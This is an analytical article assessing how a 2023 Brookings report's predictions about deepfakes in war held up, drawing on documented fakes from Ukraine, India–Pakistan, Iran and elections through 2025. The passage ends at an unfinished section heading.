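# How the 2023 Brookings predictions about deepfakes in international conflict have held up

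## What did the report predict, and how can it be scored?

A deepfake is an audio recording, video or image made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person appears to say or do something they didn't. For the first few years, most public discussion of deepfakes was about elections, fraud and pornography. In January 2023 the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, in which Daniel Byman, Chongyang Gao, Chris Meserole and V.S. Subrahmanian asked how the technology would affect wars.

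Byman is a Georgetown University professor and Brookings fellow who works on terrorism and irregular warfare, and Meserole was research director of Brookings's AI initiative. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist, runs the Northwestern Security and AI Lab, where Gao was a doctoral student. The four wanted to warn officials about what was coming, and they wanted democracies to agree on a code of conduct. They also wanted the US government to set up a "Deepfakes Equities Process", an interagency review before anyone in government used a deepfake.

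### The Zelenskyy video

The 2023 Brookings report opens with a case from the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24, ran false surrender messages in its news ticker, and put a video on its website in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video ran for about a minute and was poorly made. Viewers noticed at once that the accent was off, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). Zelenskyy responded with a video, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took the fake down, though one copy on Twitter had passed 120,000 views.

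Byman and colleagues dated the hack and the fake Zelenskyy surrender video to 2 March 2022, but the correct date is 16 March. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, DFRLab, puts the hack on that day, and the metadata of a copy on Telegram show that the file was created two hours before it was uploaded. The press coverage cited in the Brookings report's notes is from 17 March. Balachuk (2022), in *Intelligence*, reported on 3 March that Ukrainian military intelligence thought Russia might be preparing such a video, which suggests that it was not yet online. The mistake probably comes from a Facebook post of 2 March in which Ukraine's Land Forces told people to expect a fake surrender. *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (Holroyd and Olorunselu, 2022) reproduced that post alongside the news of the fake.

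The wrong date doesn't affect the predictions, but the attribution matters more. The authors called the video "Russia's video" and later wrote that Russia had released it, which nobody has shown. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, found no claim of responsibility from the Russian government and no significant evidence of its involvement. The obvious guess is that the maker was pro-Russian, but this is unconfirmed.

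### How the authors made their own

Gao and Subrahmanian knew how easy deepfakes were to make because they had built a system that makes them, called TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with Artificial intelligence Deepfakes). It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces fakes, a discriminator classifies material as real or fake, and the generator adjusts after each round until neither improves. To imitate a target, TREAD needs the target's headshot and an audio recording, plus a 15-to-20-minute video of a "trainer" speaking. Training takes several hours for each pairing of trainer and target. The trainer can then record anything, in any language, and TREAD renders the target saying it. In the demonstration, a dead Islamic State terrorist, Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, delivers the words of Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria.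 The code was open-source and the hardware might cost no more than $10,000, so the report concluded that the intelligence services of virtually any country could do the same.

GANs have since lost ground to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise. *Why Fake?* (2026) lists diffusion methods for all three standard kinds of deepfake: swapping a face, transferring one person's expressions to another, and matching lips to speech. Byman and colleagues mentioned diffusion only briefly, adding in a note that it would "almost certainly" reach video "soon". That forecast, one of their firmest, was correct. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes how diffusion also widened the field from faces to whole scenes, which affects what counts as a deepfake.

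### Eight uses

The authors listed eight things that a deepfake could do in a conflict.

| Use | The authors' example | Who appears in the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimizing war and uprisings | A US general burning a Koran, which could feed an insurgency | A general |
| Falsifying orders | The Zelenskyy video | A president |
| Sowing confusion | A stilted address by Gabon's president, possibly fake, before a coup attempt; enemy soldiers raising a flag over a city | A president; anonymous soldiers |
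| Dividing the ranks | Leaders voicing racist remarks or laughing at the dead and wounded | Political or military leaders |
| Undermining popular support | Troops looting, running away or abusing the people they defend | Anonymous soldiers |
| Polarizing societies | White police officers shouting slurs while shooting unarmed Black men | Anonymous police |
| Dividing allies | Leaders making disdainful comments about an ally's casualties | Political leaders |
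| Discrediting leaders | A former minister in Myanmar, in a possible deepfake, saying he had bribed Aung San Suu Kyi | A former minister |

Of the report's examples, only the Zelenskyy video was a confirmed deepfake. The report acknowledged that the president of Gabon may simply have been ill, in which case people's uncertainty did the damage without any fake. Most of the other examples were hypothetical, some modeled on older forgeries. As an example of discrediting leaders, the report also cited a clip that made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk, and said that deepfakes could have done this better. That clip was a cheapfake, meaning deceptive media made without AI, such as a crude edit or old footage under a false caption.

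The looting troops and flag-raising soldiers in the last column need not look like anybody in particular. These scenes are AI-made war footage, and are deepfakes only in a broad sense of the word. The report uses this broad sense without saying so, and sometimes extends it to written text.

### Seven general predictions

Besides the list of uses, Byman and colleagues made seven broader claims, some worded much more strongly than others.

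1. Deepfakes will matter more in conflict. Their role is "only likely to grow in the coming years".
2. They will spread. The greatest danger in 2023 came from states with technical capacity, like Russia, or the money to hire it, like Saudi Arabia, but smaller states, nonstate actors and even individuals "could begin using deepfakes".
3. They will serve more than propaganda and influence operations, meaning coordinated and often covert efforts to change what a public believes or does. Use in "targeted military and intelligence operations" is "likely".
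4. They "will often fail", and even the ones that people believe will "rarely be magic policy bullets".
5. People will come to distrust genuine recordings. Audiences "may doubt fake and real communications alike".
6. Detection may stop working. "Eventually we may reach an endpoint where detection becomes infeasible", or too demanding to carry out quickly and at scale.
7. Democracies will join in. "Even some democratic governments are likely to generate and deploy them."

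The fifth claim includes the liar's dividend, law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's term for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This benefit grows as the public hears more about deepfakes, so warnings about them can also increase it.

The executive summary states that security and intelligence officials "will inevitably use" deepfakes in a wide range of operations, which is bolder than the "likely" in the body. The body's wording is fairer to score because it appears alongside the argument for it.

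### Why the predictions are hard to score

The report gives no probability or confidence level for any of its seven predictions, although it advises journalists to use the "confidence levels" that intelligence analysts attach to their judgments. Its only time frames are "coming years" and "eventually", so the claim about detection could stay open for decades.

The eight uses are flawed as predictions in a different way, because the report presents them only as possibilities. It says that states and nonstate actors "can use deepfakes for many purposes", limited only by the creativity of whoever makes them. The report would not be wrong if no one ever made a deepfake of a general burning a Koran. We can still check whether each use has occurred, and the list is a better guide if most of them have. But this measures how useful the list was to a planner, which is a weaker test than scoring a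 forecast.

Some of Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian's scenarios cannot be checked because they depend on events that have not happened. *The Deepfake Dangers Ahead*, their 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal, describes a hypothetical Chinese invasion of Taiwan that begins with a fake Taiwanese naval commander telling his forces to let the Chinese ships through.

The best forecast came four months after the Brookings report. In *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, published by the online magazine Lawfare on 24 May 2023, the four authors described fake videos of a commander telling soldiers to slaughter innocents, and of political leaders making offensive comments that shatter morale. They wrote, "These are hypotheticals now, but we expect to see real examples soon." This forecast can be scored because it describes specific content that did not yet exist, though "soon" is vague.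 Giving them until the end of 2025, about two and a half years, is generous.

### What a forecaster expecting no change would have said

In January 2023, it was safe to predict that deepfakes would play a growing part in conflict. The first prominent wartime deepfake had appeared the year before, the tools were getting cheaper, and the war in Ukraine was still going on. So each prediction should be scored against a baseline, and the natural one is a forecast that later years would look like 2022.

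That forecaster would have had more evidence than the Zelenskyy video. Twomey and colleagues compiled a timeline of the war's first months. In early March 2022, a Reddit user posted a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing peace and said it was fake. On 21 April the Ukrainian government released a deepfake, made with the Ukrainian company Reface, in which Putin strolls around Mariupol describing Russian war crimes. In June the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each took a video call from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. Two Russian pranksters claimed responsibility for the calls, and Twomey and colleagues thought the face more likely came from stitched-together interview clips or lip-syncing than from a live deepfake. The team also read 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war, and found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real footage a deepfake.

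AI-generated faces were already routine in covert influence operations by 2022. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reported that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta disrupted that year had accounts with profile photos probably generated by GANs. Meta (2022) linked one covert network to individuals associated with the US military. Meta also reported such photos in a network that promoted cooperation with the United States, apparently the same one. A portrait of a nonexistent person is not a deepfake in the narrow sense, but it shows that people tied to a democracy's armed forces were using synthetic media before the Brookings predictions.

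The no-change forecaster would have expected this record to continue, with a few crude and soon exposed fakes of national leaders each year, the occasional impersonation of an official on a call, and plenty of false alarms about real video. The report therefore earns little credit for predicting that deepfakes would often fail and that people would doubt genuine recordings, however well those predictions held up, because both patterns were visible in 2022. It was riskier to predict that deepfakes would spread to small actors and be used in targeted operations, that detection would collapse, and that democracies would use deepfakes to deceive. The Ukrainian video already satisfies a loose reading of the prediction about democracies, so that prediction is interesting only if it means deepfakes that a government wanted people to believe.

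### The grades

Each use and each general prediction gets one of four grades, based on incidents from January 2023 to December 2025. Anything from 2026 is treated as later evidence and does not change the grade. "Happened as described" requires at least one well-documented case that matches the report's wording. "Happened in part" covers cases that match only some of the wording, or in which the role of AI is disputed. "Not documented" means that no public case has come to light, though one may have occurred. "Too vague to score" is for claims that no evidence up to the end of 2025 could have counted against. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) does a similar audit, comparing the threats that detection researchers prepared for with the harm that followed, category by category.

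A predicted use counts as having happened if someone made and circulated a fake that fits it, whether or not the fake worked. Effects are much harder to score. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) point out in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that people see many messages and counter-messages over time, so researchers can seldom isolate a single deepfake as the cause of a political harm.

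Counts of deepfakes are unreliable too. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, one of the few systematic collections, started in June 2023, draws mostly on English-language posts and news from the United States, and initially left out audio-only fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 232 images and 173 videos from it and found that most of the fakes dated from 2023 and 2024. The paper attributes this to the US presidential election and better tools, which is plausible, but the collectors were also looking hardest in those years. Such figures can support a claim that deepfakes multiplied, but not an estimate of how much, especially in wars.

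The public record also overrepresents failures, because clumsy fakes are exposed and reported, while a good one sent privately to a single officer may never surface. Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian expected government deepfakes to be "among the least detectable". If they were right, the known cases will make the prediction that deepfakes often fail look more accurate than it is, and will understate both targeted operations and use by democracies.

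Each incident gets two labels. The first is the sense of "deepfake" that applies: narrow for an imitation of a real person, or broad for AI-made war footage and similar material. The senses are kept separate because a prediction can come true in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. The second label is attribution: admitted by the maker, assessed by named investigators, or unknown. The Zelenskyy video predates the window, so it belongs to the baseline. Had it appeared a year later, it would have counted as a deepfake in the narrow sense, with an unknown maker, and as a falsified order that happened as described.

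## How have deepfakes been used in wars and against individual officials?

### False orders

The first falsified order of the scoring window targeted Russians. On 5 June 2023, hackers took over several television channels and radio stations in Russia's border regions and broadcast a speech by a fake Vladimir Putin. He declared martial law and announced a general evacuation of the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions, which he said Ukrainian troops had invaded, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). The news site Semafor reported that the speech aired in the cities of Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov and also warned of a general mobilization. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the hack the same day. Radio Mir, one of the stations, said the interruption had lasted about 40 minutes.

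Some residents had already left areas near the border because of shelling, so the order to evacuate was believable. But neither outlet reported that anyone obeyed it, and no one had identified the hackers when Semafor's story appeared.

Byman and colleagues mainly had in mind false orders to soldiers, such as an order to retreat or to launch chemical weapons that don't exist. Two other fakes are closer to that. In a November 2023 clip, a fake General Valery Zaluzhny, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, told his troops to abandon their positions. In another, Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to announce a withdrawal from the town of Avdiivka, and Ukrinform's *Fake video* reported that Russian propagandists had faked the audio. The prediction about falsified orders came true under the narrow definition of deepfake, though no one has admitted making any of the three fakes. It deserves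 little credit, because the fake Zelenskyy surrender had already set the pattern in 2022.

### A pretext for war

On 22 March 2024 gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Hours later the Russian channel NTV aired a video that appeared to show Oleksiy Danilov, then Ukraine's top security official, gloating that it was "fun in Moscow today" and hoping that Ukraine would arrange such fun more often. The BBC's *Moscow attack* reports that someone had joined two interviews from the previous week and added a voice that was probably AI-generated. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* reports that Danilov had not been on the Ukrainian broadcast the clip supposedly came from.

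NTV, which belongs to the state-controlled energy company Gazprom, showed the clip on national television. Nobody has established who made it. The forecaster who assumed no change would not have expected this broadcast, because in 2022 hackers had to plant the fake Zelenskyy surrender on a Ukrainian website, whereas this clip went out on one of Russia's most popular channels.

According to the 2023 Brookings report, a deepfake could "reveal" plans for an invasion or "other nefarious intentions", and the Danilov clip does the latter. However, the report's historical examples were pretexts for starting a confrontation, such as the fake Polish attack on a German radio station in 1939. The Danilov clip appeared two years into a war and was apparently meant to blame Ukraine for an attack that another group had claimed. The prediction about legitimizing war and uprisings has therefore partly come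 true.

### Fake generals

On 6 November 2023 an explosive in a birthday present killed an aide to General Zaluzhny. The next evening, according to the Kyiv Post, the Russian Telegram channel Radio Trukha posted a video in which a fake Zaluzhny blamed Zelenskyy for the death.

Accounts of the rest differ. In DFRLab's summary, the general only accuses Zelenskyy and warns that he himself may die early. The fact-checking site StopFake quoted him telling soldiers to "disobey the criminal orders of their commanders" and enter Kyiv with their weapons. In Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi's Ouster*, he also urges civilians to take up arms. The accounts probably differ because there were several videos, which DFRLab summarized together. Myth Detector counted three in two days, including one in which the general asks people never to give him anything for his birthday.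 In the last, he complains that the media have dismissed his appeal as a deepfake. StopFake's direct quotation is the best evidence of what the first video said, and it called for both mutiny and a coup.

Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, exposed the fake on 8 November and blamed Russia. But Truthmeter's *Deepfake Video Manipulates that General Zaluzhny Is Preparing a Military Coup* pointed out that the channel describes its content as humorous, and the birthday video looks like a joke in very bad taste. Humor could be a cover, but nobody has publicly shown that the Russian state directed the channel. The video was also well timed, because earlier that evening a Ukrainian member of parliament had wrongly posted that the defense minister wanted Zaluzhny dismissed, and had deleted the post 20 minutes later. When reports of the general's resignation circulated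 in early 2024, Russian Telegram channels shared another fake call for a march on Kyiv, which RBC-Ukraine traced to a genuine speech from December.

These videos match the Brookings prediction of fakes of "military leaders questioning the authority of their superiors". The prediction about dividing the ranks held up only in the narrow sense that such fakes were made. There is no sign that any unit responded to them.

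A fake from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 had a more visible effect. On 8 May, the day after India launched strikes on Pakistan, a video showed the Pakistani military's spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, regretting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The fact-checking site Alt News matched the footage to a December 2024 press conference, where the journalists wore the same clothes and sat in the same seats. In *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Chatterjee that the voice was AI-generated and the mouth movements did not match it.

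An account on X flagged the video the day it appeared, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*, and Chatterjee's fact-check came out the next day. By then, several Indian news organizations had reported the admission as fact. The Times of India later rewrote its story, while News18 Bangla, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal took theirs down. Indian accounts spread the video, but its maker is unknown.

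Pakistani accounts later shared similar fakes of Indian commanders. The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) reported that in August an X account shared a fake of India's air chief admitting to the loss of six jets and a drone, which the Indian government debunked. Dawn found Pakistani users sharing a similar fake of India's army chief, in which he also admitted that 250 soldiers had died. The Brookings paper had described deepfakes of generals calling a war a losing proposition, meant to demoralize their own soldiers. These fakes circulated largely among people who wanted the other side to have lost, and probably did more to cheer them up than to demoralize an enemy.

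### The surrender videos

In November 2025, as Russian forces closed in on the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-made videos showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping on their way to the front. A 5 November post on X claimed that thousands were surrendering. Malashenko (2025), in *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk*, noted that the clips carried an AI tool's watermark and that Ukraine had denied any mass surrender.

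Other clips had odder flaws, including a floating stretcher and a soldier walking easily with his leg in a cast, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story that Prothom Alo republished as *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. The videos still drew millions of views. AFP found posts sharing them in six European languages, including Czech and Greek, and a Russian weekly's website and a Serbian tabloid also carried them.

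One of the most popular fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers showed a sobbing conscript who begged for help and said he was 23, though Ukraine's minimum age for conscription is 25. DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) traced the clip to a since-deleted TikTok account whose most-watched video had more than 2.1 million views. It identified the conscript's face as a Russian streamer's. Another streamer, Alexei Gubanov, a critic of Putin who lives in New York, found that someone had used his face too.

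The use of real faces makes the videos hard to classify. The clip of Gubanov falsely shows him weeping in uniform, so it is a deepfake even in the narrow sense. But viewers were supposed to see an anonymous Ukrainian, and the clip worked in the same way as the mass-surrender scenes, which are AI-made war footage. It is also unclear who made the videos. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation blamed Russia, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos* (republished version) reviewed 21 of the clips, at least half of them made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, but could not establish who had made or posted them.

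In 2023 Byman and colleagues suggested undermining popular support with fakes of troops "fleeing as cowards rather than fighting bravely". These videos closely match that description, so this use has occurred, mainly in the broad sense. Whether they reduced support for the war is unknown. They were still circulating in September 2026, when Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) debunked one.

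The videos are a poorer match for the authors' tactical scenario, in which defenders see a fake of enemy soldiers entering a city or raising a flag over it, conclude that their position is hopeless, and flee. The Pokrovsk clips showed a garrison surrendering when it was actually still fighting, but they showed no enemy flag, and much of their audience was abroad. Soldiers in Pokrovsk were also better placed than viewers abroad to know whether their unit had surrendered. The prediction that deepfakes would be used to sow confusion has partly held up, based on these videos and the fake Putin's evacuation order, which Belgorod officials thought was meant to cause panic.

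The Brookings authors later predicted in Lawfare that a fake of a commander ordering a massacre would appear soon. DFRLab's survey contains no example of one. The closest is a clip of actors in Ukrainian uniforms firing at a woman and child, which open-source researchers traced to Russian-occupied territory. Because the scene was staged, the clip was a cheapfake. DFRLab didn't claim its survey was exhaustive, and it covered only Russian operations up to April 2024. A fake massacre order may exist elsewhere, but the forecast can't be counted as correct without a documented example.

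### From Gaza to Iran

When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, AI accounted for a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled imagery online, according to a Brookings article on generative AI in the 2026 Iran war. During the Gaza war, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hijacked streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada and showed viewers a newscast about Gaza with an AI-generated anchor. Microsoft called it the first Iranian influence operation in which AI was a key component, according to The Cipher Brief. The anchor doesn't seem to have imitated any particular person, so this was a deepfake only in the broad sense.

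Cheapfakes were still common in May 2025. EBU Spotlight's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* found old war footage and computer game clips presented as the fighting between India and Pakistan. Cheapfakes also explain a mistake by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2025 it accused China of using fake accounts to spread AI images of "debris" from planes that Chinese weapons had destroyed, supposedly to hurt sales of France's Rafale fighter and promote China's J-35, as IANS's *China behind disinformation campaign after Operation Sindoor* reported at the time.

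The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) corrects this, replacing the reference to AI images with mislabeled photographs and video-game clips and identifying the Chinese plane as the J-10. The commission still holds that China took an active part in the campaign. In an Associated Press story carried by The Independent, French officials said the Rafale fakes included AI-generated content, but French military officials could not link the online campaign directly to the Chinese government. The episode is therefore weak evidence that China used AI, though it is good evidence that a video-game screenshot is often enough to mislead people.

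The balance changed a month later in the war between Israel and Iran, according to Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organization, in EDMO's *The First AI War*. When Israel struck Tehran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh's staff expected the usual old pictures but found none, because residents were posting so much real footage. AI-made material appeared after Iran fired back. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted a video of Tel Aviv in ruins taken from a TikTok account that specializes in imaginary scenes of destruction. State television showed a picture of a downed Israeli F-35 that was almost certainly AI-generated, and didn't retract the claim until 10 July. Other fakes favored Israel, including one of a crowd of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!", and Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the Israeli foreign minister's video of the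 strike on Evin Prison.

Nearly all of this was AI-generated war footage with almost no recognizable people in it. Good counts are scarce. The Cipher Brief reported that the three most-watched fakes had over 100 million views combined, and attributed to EDMO the finding that generative AI had produced more misinformation than traditional methods. Factnameh's analysis has no such count. Its claims that AI was central and that the volume was unprecedented are the judgment of people who had monitored Iranian misinformation since 2017.

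This evidence is enough to grade the first general prediction, that the role of deepfakes would grow, as having happened as described. Their use grew well beyond the few crude fakes of leaders each year that a no-change forecast would have predicted. But most of the growth came from a kind of material that the Brookings paper mentioned only in passing, and the evidence for growth would be much weaker if it included only imitations of real people.

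The second prediction, that deepfakes would spread to smaller states, nonstate actors and individuals, also came true. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* said cautiously that they "could begin using" deepfakes, though a Reddit user had already made a fake Putin in 2022. Such people have since gained more reach. The paper predicted that technically capable or rich states would be the main danger at first and that everyone else would catch up later. Instead, a state newspaper was taking its war footage from a hobbyist on TikTok. Because Sora produces a clip from a written description, the makers of the surrender videos needed none of the equipment or hours of training required by TREAD, the paper's own system.

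Evidence from 2026 points the same way. The New York Times, as quoted in Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks of the US-Israeli war with Iran. Cyabra, a company that tracks influence campaigns, reported that what it called a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign got over 105 million views on TikTok, 72% of the campaign's total. FDD, a think tank hawkish on Iran, blamed networks linked to the Iranian government for most of the videos in *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026). That may be right, but real people probably did much of the sharing, since Cyabra judged only 19% of the accounts it analyzed to be inauthentic. These figures can't be compared with 2025 because nobody counted the earlier war in the same way.

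### Calls to officials

Publicly documented deepfakes aimed at a single person are rarer. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. The caller asked about the coming election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. According to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle*, Cardin grew suspicious, ended the call and reported it to the State Department, which told him it was a deepfake.

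The Senate's security office thought the deepfake Zoom call to Maryland Sen. Cardin stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability", according to AP's *Sophistication of AI-backed operation targeting senator points to future of deepfake schemes*. It was more advanced than the calls that European mayors took in 2022 from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv, which may not have used a live deepfake. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation* revealed that the FBI investigated. Intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran, according to FOX 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call*.

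In mid-June 2025 someone used an AI-generated voice to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, leaving voicemails for two of them. The State Department concluded in a 3 July cable that the likely goal was "gaining access to information or accounts" (quoted by Reuters in Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the department had warned all its embassies and consulates. Goldman (2025), writing a week after the cable, knew of no public evidence that the messages had worked.

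Soldiers have also been targets. DFRLab describes a Zoom call in which hackers used doctored footage of former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko to get members of Ukraine's International Legion to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelenskyy. The hackers blamed the flaws in the picture on a poor connection. The Kyiv Independent traced the operation to Russian disinformation actors. The deception succeeded, but the hackers used it for propaganda by leaking the recording.

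The third general prediction, that deepfakes would go well beyond propaganda and serve "targeted military and intelligence operations", has partly come true. The Rubio messages look like an attempt to gather intelligence, though a criminal might want the same access. Cardin's caller may have wanted information or just an embarrassing clip. No investigator has publicly tied either case to a state, and neither was a military operation.

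The predictions may have held up better than the public record suggests, since Cardin's call became public only because he noticed something was wrong. But there would be just as few known cases if hardly anyone were making such calls, so the possibility of undetected successes isn't a reason to raise the grade.

### Byman's view in 2026

Byman returned to the subject in Foreign Policy on 18 March 2026, just over two weeks into the war with Iran. In his essay, reposted as QOSHE's *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026), he relied on Cyabra to attribute the campaign to Iran. He wrote that the regime wanted to raise morale at home, win over audiences abroad, and weaken American and Israeli support for the war. His examples were mostly explosions in Tel Aviv and strikes on American warships, and he called all of them deepfakes. He also cited as a precedent the commission's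 claim about the Rafale and the J-35, the version that names the wrong Chinese plane.

In 2023 Byman and his co-authors complained that the public had "fixated" on propaganda and influence operations, and argued that targeted uses deserved more attention. The 2026 essay, by contrast, is almost entirely about public opinion and morale. Its only example of a false order is the Zelenskyy video, and it doesn't mention Cardin or Rubio. One reason is surely that any targeted operations in a war two weeks old would still have been secret. But the essay's focus also matches the incidents of 2023 to 2025, in which mass persuasion was much easier to find than deception of a particular commander or official.

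Byman also seemed to expect more from propaganda than he had in 2023, when the report warned that deepfakes would rarely be "magic policy bullets". Three years later he wrote that the struggle over narratives in future wars would be "nearly as consequential as the fighting itself". As evidence he cited the number of fakes and the millions of views they received, but no measurement of whether they had changed anyone's mind.

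## Did deepfakes sway elections, and can people still tell what is real?

Changes in opinion are easier to detect in elections than in wars, since pollsters question voters beforehand and officials count the votes afterward. Three of the eight uses that Byman and colleagues listed in 2023 concern politics more than combat: discrediting leaders, polarizing societies and dividing allies. There is good evidence of fakes meant to discredit leaders, some of fakes meant to polarize societies, and very little of fakes meant to divide allies.

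### Fakes with political aims

The 2023 Brookings paper described possible deepfakes of a leader saying callous things or sneering at casualties. This use has since occurred, in the narrow sense of deepfake. In March 2024, a fake video showed Oleksiy Danilov gloating over the Crocus City Hall attack, though nobody has established who made it.

Russian operations used similar fakes in elections. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which tracks foreign information manipulation and interference, found that Russia targeted elections in at least six countries in 2025. It highlighted AI videos that impersonated specific people in Moldova's parliamentary election (EEAS, 2026). Two networks, Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, had switched from generic AI voiceovers to cloned voices. Storm-1516 and other networks also spread partisan stories disguised as the work of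 Western news outlets.

Domestic campaigns have used deepfakes against opponents too. *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes one that a political action committee put in an attack ad on X during the 2024 US elections. In February 2023, a month after the Brookings report came out, a suspected deepfake clip of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, circulated. A researcher who co-wrote *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) told CBS Chicago that the audio was probably fake.

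The most dramatic outcome came in Turkey's 2023 presidential election, where a candidate withdrew after a sex tape circulated widely, but the tape may not have been a deepfake. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it only as "alleged" to be AI-generated and "purportedly" the work of a hostile state. The Brookings example from Gabon is similarly uncertain. In both countries, the recording did political damage before anyone had established whether it was a deepfake.

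The best-known domestic fake was in effect a false order, addressed to voters instead of soldiers, and it doesn't fit any of the three political uses. In January 2024, a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice asked people not to vote in New Hampshire's presidential primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make it, who said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

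The Brookings prediction that deepfakes would be used to polarize societies has come true in part. Its example was a fake of racist police violence. The nearest well-documented state operation came before Germany's 2025 election, when Russian accounts shared AI-generated pictures of German landscapes engulfed in chaos and crime. EEAS judged that they were meant to discredit one party and promote its opponents. The pictures were deepfakes only in the broad sense, and they showed a country falling apart, not one group attacking another. In the United States, the political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had stirred "partisan animus" quite effectively in 2024 by cementing misleading views of candidates.

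Fakes meant to divide allies are the hardest to find. In 2024 a deepfake showed a US State Department official commenting on the use of American weapons inside Russia. Iyer (2024), in *Assessing AI and the Future of Armed Conflict*, called its provenance "unclear". The use of those weapons was a sensitive subject between Washington and Kyiv, and the man who posed as Ukraine's former foreign minister on a call with Senator Cardin also asked about it. But the fake could equally have been meant to anger Russians. The Brookings wording covers any behavior that would "fray" a relationship between countries, which is broad enough to count this use as having partly happened, though that assessment rests on one video by an unknown maker.

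### How much AI content do states make?

Two organizations have published counts covering much of 2023 to 2025, but neither counts deepfakes. Microsoft counts "samples" of AI-made content that it attributes to hostile states, sorted by posting date. AP's *Microsoft* (2025) reported more than 200 in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, reported that the July 2025 count was more than four times the July 2024 count. Both described the same chart in the company's annual security report, Microsoft (2025). The two figures are compatible, because anything that has more than quadrupled has also more than doubled, but the size of the last year's growth is uncertain.

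The EU's figures are easier to interpret. EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, of which 147, or 27%, involved AI, up from 41 the year before. An incident is a deliberate attempt to deceive, often made up of many posts. "Involving AI" covers fake videos and cloned voices, but also machine-written articles, translation and comments posted by bots, so an incident can be counted without including a deepfake.

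Both counts also depend on where the analysts looked. The EEAS doesn't monitor every region or language, and it warns that its sample isn't representative. It found 88% of the material on X, partly because X's data is easier to get than that of most large platforms. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% were unattributed but showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The figures are good evidence that states made much more use of AI, which supports the grade already given for growth, but they don't show how many of the fakes imitated a real person.

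Byman and colleagues missed a change in propagandists' methods. They thought a propagandist might plan a series of deepfakes, so that denying one led to further "revelations", but each fake was still meant to be believed. Microsoft instead describes groups moving "from spectacle to saturation", posting so much synthetic material that audiences stop caring and detection systems can't keep up. The EEAS reached a similar conclusion about operators who value a constant presence over a well-chosen target. The failure of any single video matters less to such groups.

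### Did the fakes work?

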